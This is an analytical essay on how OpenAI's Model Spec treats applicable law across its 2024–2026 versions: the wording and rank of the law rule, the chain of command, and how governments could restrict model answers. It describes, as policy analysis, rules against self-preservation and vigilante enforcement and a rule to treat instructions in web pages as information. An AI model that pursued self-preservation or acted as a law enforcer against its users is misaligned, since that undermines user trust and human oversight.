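# Applicable law in OpenAI's Model Spec, from 2024 to 2026

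## The Model Spec, its versions and three roles law could play

The Model Spec is a public document in which OpenAI, the American company that makes ChatGPT, describes how it intends its AI models to behave. It covers what a model should do when instructions conflict, which requests it should refuse, how it should treat disputed questions and how open it should be about its limits. OpenAI published the first draft on 8 May 2024 and has issued seven more dated versions, the latest on 29 October 2026.

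One of the Model Spec's rules deals with applicable law, the law that governs a given use, which may depend on where the developer and the user are. In everyday use the rule is straightforward. For example, the model declines when someone asks how to get away with shoplifting. Requests from governments are harder, because a government can change what is lawful. Whether that gives a government influence over the model depends on the role law plays in the Spec, and "the model complies with the law" can describe at least three different roles.

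### Who writes it, and for whom

OpenAI's *Introducing the Model Spec* (2024) presented the first draft as guidelines for the researchers and trainers who do reinforcement learning from human feedback, the stage of training that adjusts the model using people's judgements of sample answers. Nearly two years later, OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) named humans as the primary audience, ahead of the model. OpenAI wants employees, users, developers, researchers and policymakers to be able to read about the intended behaviour and debate it.

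Anyone at OpenAI can comment on the Spec or propose a change. Dozens of employees have contributed wording, many more weigh in, including the legal, policy and global affairs teams, and a broad group from across the company approves the final version. Outsiders can influence the text, but they have no part in approving it in the process OpenAI describes. For *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI surveyed over 1,000 people worldwide and compared their views with the Spec. It found that they largely agreed with the Spec, and it adopted some changes where they did not.

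The Spec opens with three goals: to empower developers and users, to prevent serious harm, and to maintain OpenAI's "license to operate". The first draft had a cruder version of the last goal, "Reflect well on OpenAI", which the company explained as respecting social norms and applicable law. Maintaining a license to operate is a reason to care about law apart from the harm an illegal act may do. For example, to keep doing business in a country, a company can obey a statute it thinks harmful. OpenAI wants the goals to help resolve doubts about how to apply the rest of the text, but does not mean them as direct instructions to the model.

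The usage policies are a separate document that binds customers. They set out how people may use ChatGPT and the API, which other firms use to build OpenAI's models into their own products. The Spec describes how the model should behave. OpenAI illustrated the division in 2024 with a shopkeeper who asks which shoplifting methods to look out for, a question the model should answer. If someone then uses the answer to steal, OpenAI regards that as human misuse rather than misbehaviour by the model. The misuse falls under the usage policies and may lead to action against the account.

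A government ministry could receive an answer that fully complies with the Spec and still break the terms on which it bought access. The model could also refuse a request from the ministry that the usage policies permit. A passage of the Spec is stronger evidence of what OpenAI wants the model to do than of what OpenAI has agreed with anyone.

### The eight versions

The table below draws on OpenAI's announcements where they exist: the 2024 post, *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025) for the second version, and *Model Release Notes* for the four from September 2025 to August 2026. The last row relies on the release note reproduced by Releasebot, an aggregator of software announcements, in *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*, and on the account of the changelog in Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026).

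| Version | Main change |
|---|---|
| 8 May 2024 | First draft: three objectives, six rules (one of them on applicable laws) and ten default behaviours |
| 12 February 2025 | Major rewrite around a chain of command, with an explicit commitment to intellectual freedom; OpenAI puts the text in the public domain |
| 11 April 2025 | Interim revision; OpenAI had said in February that it would stop writing a blog post for every update |
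| 12 September 2025 | "Platform" level becomes "root" and moves above system level; new principles for agents that act in the world |
| 27 October 2025 | Wider guidance on mental health, and a new section on users' ties to the people around them |
| 18 December 2025 | Principles for users under 18 |
| 18 August 2026 | Clarifications on teenagers and on false premises; new section on the model's capabilities and limits |
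| 29 October 2026 | Reorganisation around five values; new guidance on context and human oversight; most style guidance goes; "GPT" replaces "the assistant" |

The list is probably complete. OpenAI archives the released versions on GitHub and describes the text of 12 February 2025 there as the second release, so no release came between it and the first draft. The company's release notes contain no further Spec update between May 2025 and August 2026. Infobae dates the version before October's to 18 August, and Releasebot, whose listing runs to 24 November 2026, lists no Spec update after 29 October. A revision too small for a release note could still be missing from these sources.

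None of these announcements presents a change to the rule on law as news, but the text on law can change without an announcement. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, by the blogger thezvi, compares the October 2026 text with its predecessor and finds the two philosophically and practically similar, with the same red-line principles (OpenAI's commitments on severe harms, human control and privacy) and a basically unchanged hierarchy. But the newer description of what the highest-ranking rules are for puts less weight on preventing physical harm, and more on not exposing private information and not violating applicable laws. thezvi thought this was a bad change. Neither OpenAI's release note nor Infobae's summary mentions it, so anyone tracking how the Spec treats law has to compare the wording itself.

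### The levels of authority

Every rule in the Spec, and every instruction a model receives, has a level of authority. When two of them conflict, the model should follow the one with the higher level, in spirit as well as in letter. OpenAI calls this ranking the chain of command. From the top:

- Root level: the highest rank. Only the Model Spec itself sets rules here, and nobody can override them in a conversation.
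- System level: rules that OpenAI alone can set or change, including by system message, a block of instructions that the model receives along with the conversation. Developers and users cannot override them.
- Developer level: instructions from a customer who builds on OpenAI's API.
- User level: instructions from end users, together with defaults that users or developers can override if they do so explicitly.
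- Guideline level: the weakest defaults, which context alone can override.

The model should refuse to help a user make a bomb, because the rule against it ranks above user level. If a user asks to be roasted, the model should generally oblige, because the default against abuse ranks below the user's request. Truthfulness and objectivity are user-level rules, so a user can explicitly ask for a one-sided text, but the model should not write one just because it guesses that the user would like it.

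Until September 2025, the top level was called "platform" and had the same authority as the system level. OpenAI then renamed it "root" and placed it above the system level, so that readers could see which parts of the Spec nobody can override in any conversation. On paper, the change also constrains OpenAI, because a system message it writes for one product can no longer displace a root-level rule. OpenAI can still rewrite the Spec, however, and it does move rules between levels, so a statement about a rule's rank needs a date. In October 2026, for example, it moved the principle on controlling side effects, which concerns what an agent changes in the world while doing its task, from root level to user level.

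### How far models follow the text

OpenAI does not claim that its models already behave as the Spec describes. It usually writes for behaviour zero to three months ahead.

In *SpecEval*, Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues (2025) tested 16 models from six developers. They took 46 statements from OpenAI's Spec, used OpenAI's gpt-4.1 to generate prompts testing each one, and kept 20 prompts per statement, for a total of 920. A language model then judged whether each answer adhered to the statement. When an OpenAI model was both respondent and judge, the score was 0.759. Anthropic and Google models, tested the same way on their developers' own documents, scored 0.816 and 0.64. The paper also reports an average of 79% for gpt-4.1, with lower scores on avoiding political manipulation. It does not discuss any result for the law rule. Some low scores reflect the Spec's wording. For example, judges failed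 models for explaining CPR because the Spec called for generic advice only.

Those models are now old. In March 2026 OpenAI released its own test suite, Model Spec Evals, and reported broad improvement over time. It attributed a small part of that improvement to measuring older models against newer rules. According to CNA, OpenAI said on 29 October 2026 that its current models do not yet fully reflect the updated Spec.

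### Floor, ceiling, sufficient condition

Models don't always follow the Model Spec, so a model that breaks the law or refuses a harmless request is not evidence of what OpenAI intends. The claims below are about the Spec's text.

The floor is the claim that the model should help only with lawful requests, though it may refuse some of those too. One unlawful request that the model should help with under the Spec would refute this claim.

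The sufficient condition is the claim that the model should help with any lawful request. A single lawful request that the model should refuse would disprove it. This claim is the converse of the floor, so either can be true without the other. If both were true, legality alone would determine whether the model should help.

The ceiling is a claim more about answers than about requests. Under it, a legal requirement can cut or change any answer, and no principle of the Spec can override that requirement. The claim would be refuted by a single principle that OpenAI would have the model follow even when applicable law requires otherwise. A case in which the law requires nothing can't test the claim, because no legal requirement conflicts with the principle.

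Suppose a user asks for a short biography of the local mayor that includes her home address. The address is in a public register, and anyone may lawfully print it. If the model should still leave it out to protect her privacy, then lawfulness is not a sufficient condition for helping. The example is consistent with law as a floor, which doesn't require the model to help with every lawful request, and with law as a ceiling, because no law requires anything here.

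If parliament makes it an offence to publish an official's address and the model should still supply it, then law is not a floor. It is not a ceiling either, because the law required the model to omit the address and the answer still included it.

The law could change once more, so that printing addresses is legal again but anyone who publishes a mayor's biography must leave out criminal convictions without saying so. This mayor has a conviction, but the user has broken no law by asking for her biography, and the model could comply with the statute by writing a shorter one. If the model should leave out the conviction and not mention the omission, the ceiling holds in this case. If it should mention the conviction, or at least tell the user that something is missing, the ceiling is false. The floor does not determine what the shorter biography should disclose.

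The floor and the ceiling overlap where the law forbids the answer itself. If the law forbids what a user plans to do but not answering a question about it, only the floor calls for a refusal. Only the ceiling covers cases where the law requires an altered answer to a lawful request.

"Refuse" here includes withholding part of a request while helping with the harmless rest, because in September 2025 OpenAI replaced its older style of refusal with what it calls safe completion, which is meant to give more helpful and transparent responses near a safety boundary. OpenAI acknowledged in the first draft that whether a use is "lawful" can depend on the jurisdictions in which the developer and the user are located, so a counterexample has to be lawful, or unlawful, under the law that applies to that particular use.

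All three claims are universal, so one clear exception disproves a claim, but no number of consistent examples proves it. In one of OpenAI's published examples, a user asks for a business plan for a tobacco company. The model should write the plan, and it would violate the Spec if it made the user justify the venture ethically first. This is consistent with the sufficient condition, but it is only one lawful request. The hard rules, those at root and system level, don't support the sufficient condition either. OpenAI describes them as mostly prohibitive, and a prohibition can require a model to refuse a request but not to help with one. Even an absolute ban on breaking the law would establish only the floor.

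OpenAI intended the "Stay in bounds" section of the February 2025 version to cover every reason its models should refuse a request. If any of those reasons applies to a lawful request, the sufficient condition fails for that version. The condition seems to fail for the first draft, because one of its six rules told the model not to respond with "not safe for work" content, much of which is legal in the United States.

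The three claims would give very different powers to a government that controls its own legislature. If the law is only a floor, the government can stop the model from helping other people with something by outlawing it, but it cannot make the model work for the government. If the law is a ceiling, the government can change what the model tells everyone under its jurisdiction. If legality is a sufficient condition for the model's help, the government can get that help with any project by legalising it first.

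## What the rule on applicable law has said, from 2024 to 2026

OpenAI has changed how far the model's duty to follow the law extends. The Spec's section "Comply with applicable laws" (the law rule) has had at least three wordings since May 2024. The duty's scope matters because a government can stop the model from helping with an activity by outlawing it only if the duty covers that activity.

| Version | Operative words | Whose illegality counts | Which country's law | What the model should do |
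|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Not "promote, facilitate, or engage in" illegal activity | The user's and the model's | Depends on where the developer and the user are | Refuse |
| February 2025 | Not "engage in illegal activity" | The model's | As before | Refuse to produce illegal content or take illegal actions |
| October 2025 | "Operate within applicable legal constraints" | The model's, and OpenAI's as its operator | As before, plus local law where OpenAI adapts a product to one country | Stay within the law, consistent with the red-line principles |

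### From users' crimes to the model's own

In the first draft, OpenAI said the model should not engage in, facilitate or promote illegal activity. A model engages in illegal activity when it breaks the law itself, facilitates it when it helps someone else break the law, and promotes it when it encourages someone to do so. Suppose a landlord says he wants to evict a tenant without the notice the law requires, and asks which removal firms work on Sundays. A list of firms is harmless in itself, but here it would facilitate an illegal eviction, so the model should decline under this wording.

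OpenAI's only addition about which country's law applies was a note that legality can depend on where the developer and the user are. OpenAI did not explain which law the model should follow when the two countries' laws differ. For example, a Canadian who lawfully grows cannabis at home might use an app from a firm in a country that bans it.

OpenAI's own legal exposure seems to be the reason for a different part of the draft, a default for regulated topics. Under this default, the model should give legal, medical and financial information but not regulated advice. If a user reports getting dizzy on standing up, for example, the model should describe common causes and suggest seeing a doctor, but not diagnose a condition.

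In the version of 12 February 2025, OpenAI (2025) removed "promote" and "facilitate", leaving a ban on engaging in illegal activity, "including producing content that's illegal or directly taking illegal actions". The landlord's list isn't illegal content, and looking up removal firms isn't an illegal action, so this wording gives the model no clear reason to withhold the list. The note on jurisdictions stayed the same.

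The new wording could still cover some help with users' crimes. In many legal systems, knowingly helping with a crime is also an offence, and the word "including" suggests that OpenAI didn't mean its two examples to be exhaustive. But the wording would cover only help that the law forbids, and much of what makes a crime easier is legal.

OpenAI also changed "should not" to "must not". The change probably means little, because the February ban on information hazards uses "should not" and has the same rank.

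The removal fits a wider change in the Spec. In *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* (2025), thezvi credited John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, with observing that several rules stated arbitrarily in the first draft now followed from broader principles. OpenAI treated help with a user's theft as a matter of legal compliance in the first draft, but discusses it under harm and the user's intentions in the February version.

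By 27 October 2025, OpenAI (2025) had replaced the ban with a duty to "operate within applicable legal constraints". The duty is broader in one respect, because it covers legal requirements as well as prohibitions. A law might require a warning label, for example, or the removal of a passage, in which case the model must tell the user about the change. The rule also mentions local deployments for the first time. These are versions of a product that OpenAI adapts to one country, and should follow that country's law.

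The October text is clearer about who has to comply with the law. A model is not a legal person and no court can fine it, so "illegal activity" by a model has to mean activity that would be illegal for a person or company responsible for it. The earlier wordings don't name that party. In the October commentary, OpenAI writes that "we" will operate within legal constraints, and gives universal access to AI as the reason. A company that breaks a country's laws may have to stop serving the people who live there.

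The duty matters most when a model can act on its own. A separate October rule on autonomy bars an agent from hacking anything unless applicable instructions explicitly authorise it. A user can authorise an attack on her own server to test its defences, but she has no legal power to authorise one on her neighbour's router. If she tells the agent to attack the router anyway, the rule on applicable law still forbids it, because the attack would be the model's own illegal act.

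### Dating the current wording

The words "operate within applicable legal constraints" probably date from 12 September 2025. The October rule is at system level, which was not separate from the top level until September. It also depends on the red-line principles, which are not in the February text. OpenAI's September release note lists expanded context on the company's goals in the Spec's overview, which now contains the red-line principles, and improvements to "Stay in bounds", the part that contains the law rule.

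The note for 27 October is a poor match. It covers mental health, users' ties to other people and instructions that reach the model through tools, followed by "minor copy edits and clarifications". Replacing a ban on illegal activity with a longer rule about local law seems too large a change to be called a copy edit. But the September note doesn't mention the law rule by name either, so the September date is an inference.

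April 2025 is a less likely origin. In its revision of 11 April, OpenAI (2025) kept the February goal of protecting the company from "legal and reputational harm", but it had not yet separated the system level from the top level. That revision could therefore have changed the rule's operative words but not its rank.

The October 2025 wording of the law rule most likely survived the next two updates, though the evidence is OpenAI's release notes and not the text of the rule itself. The December 2025 note describes principles for teenagers and minor edits. An unofficial partial copy on CSDN, a Chinese site for software developers, appears to come from that version and has the same red-line principles as October's. This suggests that the principles the law rule refers to hadn't changed, but it doesn't establish the wording of the rule. The August 2026 note lists several changes, none of them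 to the law rule, and then mentions "a few other small changes and copy edits".

The version of 29 October 2026 is harder to judge, because OpenAI reorganised the whole document. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (2026) explains that models need good judgement in situations their instructions don't explicitly address. Infobae's summary of the changelog includes no change to the law rule, but it does include a new principle on following relevant social norms. One of OpenAI's 2024 objectives had paired social norms with applicable law.

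thezvi's comparison provides two more clues. The heavier emphasis on "violating applicable laws" in the description of root-level rules was a change of degree, because OpenAI had already listed violations of law there in February and October 2025. The comparison also reports a new note that the model should not get around a prohibition by delegating the task or acting indirectly. Under the February 2025 wording, with its reference to "directly" taking illegal actions, an agent that passed the illegal step to another agent might have seemed to comply. The note closes that gap. These are secondhand accounts, however, and OpenAI may have reworded the law rule itself without any of them recording it.

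### Mowshowitz's objection

Zvi Mowshowitz quoted the rule's first wording in *On OpenAI's Model Spec* (2024) and objected that it "is not the law, at least in the United States". He pointed out that, by default, American law protects speech that explains in a general way how to do something illegal, though he allowed for exceptions.

OpenAI's 2024 rule "Comply with applicable laws" required more than compliance. For example, a publisher breaks no law by selling a history of art forgery that describes how forgers aged their canvases, even though a reader who wants to forge a painting may find it useful. But if a model gave the same description to someone who admitted wanting to sell a fake, it would arguably facilitate a crime, and under the 2024 wording it should decline.

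OpenAI is free to set a stricter standard than the law's, so the objection shows only that the heading gave the wrong reason for the refusal. That matters for judging how much influence governments have, because a refusal that OpenAI chose looks identical to one that a legislature imposed. The note on jurisdictions offers only a partial defence. Some countries may punish explanations that the United States protects, but foreign law doesn't explain the refusal when both the developer and the user are American.

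The February 2025 wording largely resolves the objection as it applies to the law rule, because a lawful explanation is not "content that's illegal" and giving one is not an illegal action. The October wording does too, because a model that gives a lawful explanation doesn't step outside any legal constraint. But a user who wants a detailed explanation of a crime may still not get one, because OpenAI restricts such explanations under another rule.

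### Where help with users' crimes went

That rule, "Don't provide information hazards", was one of the six rules in the first draft. In both the February and October 2025 texts, it bars "detailed, actionable steps" for activities that are illicit, could harm people or property, or could lead to critical or large-scale harm. On a literal reading, the model should withhold detailed steps for an illicit activity even if nobody would get hurt.

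The amount of detail therefore matters a great deal. OpenAI's main example is methamphetamine. The model must not give a recipe with precise quantities, temperatures or durations, even if the user calls the question historical or informational. It may describe the drug in general, name its chemical components without ratios, and explain its dangers and legal status. The only exception to the ban on restricted content is for certain requests to transform material the user supplied.

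A question can concern a dangerous subject without triggering the rule. If a user asks whether the United States regulates the Ebola virus under its Select Agents programme, which controls dangerous pathogens and toxins, the model should answer that it does, in the top tier. But the model should refuse outright to explain how to multiply a tiny sample of a pathogen into a usable quantity.

OpenAI also changed how the model should decline. In the February text, the model responds with only an apology when asked for the steps to build a large remotely detonated bomb. In the October text, it still withholds the weapon instructions but offers to explain the general engineering process behind remotely activated devices in safe fields such as consumer electronics.

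OpenAI doesn't define "illicit", and the rule has no note on jurisdictions like the one in the law rule. This could decide how the model answers a question about home-grown cannabis, though it hardly matters for methamphetamine. If "illicit" means illegal where the user lives, the Canadian should get detailed growing instructions and a user in a stricter country should not. Each legislature can then change what its own residents receive. If the word has one meaning worldwide, the model will either refuse some lawful requests or assist with some illegal ones. The first reading fits better with the rest of the Spec, where OpenAI repeatedly ties legality to location, but the text supports either.

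Other rules cover particular kinds of wrongdoing. Even if a developer authorises a library assistant to print any book in full, the model should decline to reproduce one under copyright. It should also refuse to bypass a newspaper's paywall or to compile the home addresses and credit card details of a company's staff. OpenAI based these rules on creators' rights and privacy, so the model doesn't have to work out whether a court would find a violation. In 2024 OpenAI described all six of its original rules as helping to ensure "safety and legality".

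In one of the 2025 examples, which concerns forgery, a user asks how to replicate a doctor's signature to speed up an insurance claim. The model should decline to help with the signature, then offer information on appealing the insurer's decision, finding a patient advocate or contacting the hospital's billing department. OpenAI marks a bare refusal as a violation. The user's goal is legitimate even though the proposed method is improper, so the model should keep helping with the goal.

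### Shoplifting and "legal insider trading"

The first draft, in 2024, used two shoplifting examples to illustrate the rule on applicable law. Since February 2025, OpenAI has placed them under "Assume best intentions", the rule on interpreting ambiguous requests. The expected responses are the same: the model should refuse to give tips for getting away with shoplifting but should tell a shopkeeper which methods to watch for.

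The ideal reply to the shopkeeper changed, however. In 2024 it began a list of common methods, and OpenAI didn't specify how detailed the list should be. In the 2025 texts OpenAI specifies a list "without detailed instructions for how to carry them out", which brings the reply into line with the information-hazard rule. A shopkeeper who needs to know that thieves hide goods in prams doesn't need instructions for doing it smoothly.

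The refusal is harder to derive from the rules. A few general tips for thieves might be lawful to write, as Mowshowitz's objection implies, so the 2025 rule on applicable law doesn't clearly forbid them. They might also be too vague to count as "detailed, actionable steps". Yet OpenAI says the model should refuse, explaining that it may provide information in one framing that it would refuse in another. An openly criminal purpose can therefore count against a request even when the information is fairly harmless.

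The same holds for phishing emails, which OpenAI discussed when it announced the first draft. A security company may want fake ones to train fraud-detection software, while a scammer may want the same text to defraud people. OpenAI accepts that sorting such requests by purpose will sometimes fail, since someone can pose as a shopkeeper to learn how to steal. But it considers it impractical to withhold all knowledge that could in theory be misused.

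In the second example, the user types only "legal insider trading". The user might be a student, a company director who wants to sell shares, or someone looking for a way around the rules. The model should explain that insiders may trade shares in their own companies if they follow the rules of their country's securities regulator. It should not reply that insider trading is illegal and unethical, which OpenAI marks as a violation. That reply is also legally wrong because it treats lawful trades as crimes.

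The model doesn't need proof that a request is lawful before it helps. If some reasonable readings of an ambiguous request fit the Spec and others don't, the model should assume the better intention and not judge the user. A request like "how to trade on my boss's secret merger plans" is much harder to read charitably.

### Following the law without enforcing it

A model with a general goal of upholding the law might go beyond declining a request and report a user to the police, or lock a suspected fraudster out of an account. OpenAI rules out such a goal in "No other objectives", a root-level section added in September 2025. In the October text, the goals that the model must not pursue include "acting as an enforcer of laws or morality", with whistleblowing and vigilantism as examples. The list also includes self-preservation, gathering resources and earning revenue for OpenAI.

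Suppose an agent is sorting a company's invoices and finds several that look like tax fraud. If the user tells it to forge another, the agent should refuse, because the forgery would be its own illegal act. It can tell the user what it noticed, since the Spec lets the model push back politely, but it shouldn't send the invoices to the tax office on its own initiative. The duty to obey the law limits how the model does its work and doesn't make it responsible for correcting what other people do.

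OpenAI applies the same reasoning to its largest goal, benefiting humanity. *Our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes this as the company's own goal and says models should follow the chain of command rather than pursue it autonomously. If a model could set aside its instructions whenever it judged that justice required it, users would have to trust its reading of the evidence and the law. For example, an agent reviewing forty invoices may find an error without knowing that an accountant has already corrected it.

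The ban has a drawback when the fraud is real and the user is committing it, because telling the user then achieves nothing. A human bookkeeper might feel obliged to go further, but OpenAI accepts that the model will not.

The ban covers enforcement that the model pursues as its own goal. OpenAI allows the model to consider law and morality when doing so is "strictly instrumental to following the chain of command". A model could therefore flag suspicious transfers if a bank instructed it to. A statute requiring AI systems to report certain crimes would be a harder case, because reporting might count either as following the rule on applicable law or as the enforcement that a higher-ranking section prohibits. OpenAI gives no example of such a conflict.

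OpenAI does some enforcement itself, using automated monitoring to detect possible violations of its usage policies. After a human has reviewed a case, the company may refer it to law enforcement if it involves an imminent threat of serious physical harm or another severe risk to public safety. Illegality alone doesn't meet that standard. The would-be shoplifter may lose an account, but nothing in this passage suggests that OpenAI would call the police. A user who describes a plan to attack someone tomorrow could well be referred, even if the model only refused to help.

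### Law as a floor

The minimum claim is that the model should help only with lawful requests. How far this is true depends on whether the law forbids the model's answer or only what the user plans to do with it.

Under the February 2025 wording, the model must at least obey the law, even when the law forbids an answer, and the rule itself contains no exception. The October 2025 wording adds one: the model should stay within legal constraints "consistent with" the red-line principles, and where those principles require it, OpenAI's models will "still provide safety-critical information". Suppose a government bans all publication of water-quality data during a cholera outbreak, and a resident asks ChatGPT whether her town's tap water is safe to drink. If the model has reliable information that it is unsafe, the October wording seems to call for an answer despite the ban.

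The sentence could also be read more cautiously, to mean that the model provides such information only as far as the law allows. But then it would add almost nothing, since the model could do that anyway, and the word "still" would be hard to explain. On the more natural reading, the model should give at least one kind of unlawful answer, so the floor does not hold in every case from that version on. The exception is narrow. OpenAI commits to providing access to safety-critical information in its own consumer products, but only encourages API developers to do the same.

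When the law forbids only what the user plans to do, the 2024 wording was stricter than later versions. For example, a user might write that she is joining an unlicensed march tomorrow, in a country where joining one is an offence, and ask for a rhyming slogan about bus fares. The slogan is legal to print. In 2024, the model should probably have declined, because the slogan would facilitate or promote an illegal march. Under the 2025 wordings, the slogan is neither illegal content nor a set of detailed steps, and the model should "never refuse a request" unless the chain of command requires it.

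The slogan is probably a second exception to the floor. OpenAI describes its list of reasons for refusal as currently comprehensive, and that list does not include a user's plan to break a law. The shoplifting example is the best evidence against this conclusion, since OpenAI wants a refusal there even for tips. But tips for getting away with theft help someone commit the offence and escape the consequences, whereas a slogan does neither. The law rule could still apply to the slogan in a country that punishes any assistance to an illegal march.

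Under the 2025 wordings, a government can restrict the model more by banning an answer than by banning an activity. If it outlaws unlicensed marches, the model should probably withhold a detailed plan for organising one, but it can still write a slogan for the march. If the government outlaws the slogan itself, the law rule applies directly and the model should not write it, unless a red-line principle overrides that rule.

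## Where law and governments rank in the chain of command

When a government bans an answer, the Model Spec's rule on applicable law gives the model a reason to withhold it. If another instruction in the conversation conflicts with that rule, the model follows whichever ranks higher. OpenAI has changed the law rule's rank at least once. In October 2025, the rule ranked below the rules on privacy, weapons and political manipulation, and OpenAI could override it.

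### From platform level to system level

In *On OpenAI's Model Spec*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz listed the six rules of the first draft. The rule about applicable law is second, after the rule to follow the chain of command. Nothing in the list suggests that the rules were ranked, so it doesn't show what the model should have done in 2024 if a law had required something that another rule prohibited, such as disclosing a person's private details.

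In February 2025, the rule on applicable law had platform-level authority, the same rank as system messages. OpenAI told the model to adhere "above all else" to the Spec and to any platform-level instructions in system messages. OpenAI could also use a system message to tell the model to follow a different version of the Spec from the one it was trained on. Developers and users couldn't override the rule on applicable law, but OpenAI perhaps could through a system message.

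By October 2025, OpenAI had put the law rule at system level, one step below the new root level. Root-level rules are the same for every copy of the model. OpenAI created the system level so that it could vary rules between products or between users of different ages. OpenAI does not explain why it put the law rule there, but an adjustable rule suits legal requirements better than a fixed one because they differ from country to country.

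Suppose a country requires a warning with every answer about betting odds. OpenAI could put the warning in the system message for that country's deployment without changing answers elsewhere. It could also use a system message to switch off part of the rule. For example, if its lawyers thought a new statute was unconstitutional, OpenAI could tell the model to disregard it during the court case. OpenAI would carry the legal risk, but going by rank, the model should follow the message.

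Root-level rules outrank the rule to comply with applicable law. If a statute requires AI services to give any landlord a tenant's personal phone number on request, the model should still decline, because the privacy rule is at root level. It should also decline if a statute requires detailed weapon instructions or propaganda aimed at one demographic group.

Root-level rules offer much less protection against laws that require silence, because most of these rules are prohibitions, and a model rarely breaks a prohibition by staying silent. The closest thing to a root-level duty to speak is in "Assume best intentions", where OpenAI says the model should not avoid or censor topics in a way that, repeated at scale, could shut some viewpoints out of public life. But this applies only "beyond the specific limitations" in "Stay in bounds", and the law rule is one of those limitations. A censorship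 law would therefore probably prevail over this passage, even though the passage ranks higher.

### Lawbreaking and the root level

The overview of the October 2025 text doesn't fit this ranking well. It lists violating laws among the things that root-level rules prevent, yet the rule about law is one level down. If obeying the law were a root-level duty, OpenAI could not use a system message to make the model disregard the disputed statute.

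The sentence is probably left over from an earlier version. In February, OpenAI described platform-level rules in the same words, except for the name of the level. When it split the top level in two, it seems to have kept the description with the upper half and moved the law rule to the lower half.

OpenAI's March 2026 post supports this explanation. It gives almost the same list of dangers, including violations of law, but applies it to the hard rules at both root and system level. On that reading, there is no contradiction. The original sentence is also true in a weaker sense, because some root-level rules prevent particular crimes, such as producing sexual content involving minors. Still, the level marked on the rule is better evidence than the overview, which OpenAI wrote mainly for human readers and placed before the instructions to the model.

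The best evidence on the October 2026 version is again thezvi's comparison. He found that the description of the root level puts more emphasis on "violating applicable laws", but that the hierarchy is fundamentally unchanged except for the rule on side effects. Infobae's summary of the changelog mentions no other change of level.

The law rule is therefore probably still at system level, though this is an inference from two secondhand accounts. If so, the mismatch has grown, because OpenAI now gives law more prominence when it describes a level the law rule doesn't belong to. If OpenAI had moved the rule to root level, it could no longer adjust the rule by system message, and neither the law rule nor the privacy rule would outrank the other when a statute conflicted with privacy.

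### How the model settles conflicts

In the October 2025 text, OpenAI describes a procedure for working out which instructions apply. The model starts with every candidate instruction from the Spec and from the plain text of system, developer and user messages. It discards any instruction that conflicts with the letter or intent of a higher-ranking one, has been replaced by a later message at the same level, or looks like a mistake. Then it follows the rest.

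The model applies this procedure regardless of how much is at stake. If a developer's urgent instruction conflicts with a root-level rule, the model follows the rule, even if the breach would be small.

When two root-level principles conflict, there is no higher instruction to follow, and OpenAI tells the model to "default to inaction". Suppose a user lets an agent delete old files but tells it not to touch the backups. The agent then finds that it has deleted an important file, which it could restore only from a backup. In the October 2025 text, the duty to limit irreversible side effects and the duty to stay within the agreed scope are both at root level, so the agent should leave the backups alone and tell the user what happened.

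Inaction is a sensible default for the root level, which consists mostly of prohibitions, because a model that does nothing usually complies with all of them. But it favors governments that want the model to stay silent over those that want it to act. If the law rule were at root level and a statute banned a topic that another root-level principle required the model to discuss, the model would stay silent, as the government wanted. The same default would not help a government that wanted the model to compile a list of protesters.

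At system level, the law rule never reaches this kind of deadlock, because a root-level rule defeats it and a system message can override it. The February 2025 version was less clear, because it put both the law rule and system messages at platform level. OpenAI told the model to do nothing when two platform-level principles conflicted, but also to follow the later of two conflicting instructions at the same level. Either provision could have applied to a system message that contradicted the law rule.

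### No rank for governments

OpenAI's ranking has no level for governments, courts or the police. In the October 2025 text, OpenAI delegates the power that remains after the root-level rules to the system level, developers and end users. The division appears to be the same a year later. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI writes the Spec and sets boundaries, developers direct their applications within those boundaries, and users direct the model's work within the limits set by both.

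An instruction's authority depends on the role of the message that contains it. The application sets that role, and the sender's public office doesn't affect it. A judge who types a question into ChatGPT has the same authority as any other user. If her court builds its own service on the API, the court's instructions to that service have the same authority as any other developer's.

OpenAI says the model should not let a lower-ranking message change how it interprets a higher-ranking rule, whether the message relies on a command, a moral appeal or a logical argument. Suppose a user writes that he works for the interior ministry and that the law obliges the model to answer him. If he is right about the law, the Model Spec's rule on applicable law applies to him as it would to anyone else, but his claimed position doesn't let him decide how the model interprets that rule.

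Official documents have even less authority than an official's own messages. By default, the model should treat instructions in web pages, attached files and quoted text only as information. If an agent opens a ministry's website and finds a notice ordering all AI systems to stop discussing a strike, it should not treat the notice as an instruction. The notice could still be good evidence of a legal ban, and the law rule would apply if the ban exists.

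### One order by three routes

Suppose a government has dissolved an opposition party, the Harbour Party, and wants AI models to stop discussing it. At first no law forbids discussing the party. The order is always the same: do not discuss the Harbour Party.

If an official types the order into ChatGPT, it has user-level authority and affects only his conversation. The model should follow it there because users can generally decide what they want to talk about. If he later asks who founded the party, his newer instruction prevails. According to thezvi's account of the October 2026 version, the model should check with him first if the new request doesn't make clear that he is lifting his restriction.

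Suppose a ministry builds an information service for residents on the API and puts the order in its developer message. A resident asks the service who led the Harbour Party. The developer outranks the user, so the model should decline and perhaps suggest something the service does cover. Similarly, in OpenAI's own examples, a recipe app's assistant declines a question about sports news, and a shop's assistant steers customers away from a competitor's products. The resident can't cancel the order by telling the model to ignore it. The ministry also has some power over the model's defaults on objectivity. But its order applies only within its own service, so the same resident can open ChatGPT and get an answer.

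The legislature then makes it an offence to publish anything about the party, and OpenAI applies the law through a system message in its deployment for that country. The restriction now covers every user and developer the deployment serves. Neither a newspaper that builds an archive search on the deployment nor the newspaper's readers can lift the restriction. The model should leave out what the law forbids, subject to the red-line principles, and tell the user that it has left something out. People in other countries still get full answers.

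The government achieves far more with a law than through messages from an official or a ministry, but only with OpenAI's help, because a legislature can't write a system message. If OpenAI doesn't send one, the law rule still requires the model to operate within legal constraints, but the model has to work out for itself what the new offence covers. For example, it has to decide whether a school timeline that mentions the party counts as publishing something about it.

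### Who decides what the law requires

OpenAI doesn't specify in the law rule who decides what the law requires. In practice, OpenAI seems to decide. In the October 2025 text, only OpenAI can give system-level instructions, whether in the Spec, in more detailed policies or in a system message. A developer who thinks OpenAI has misread a statute can't substitute another reading.

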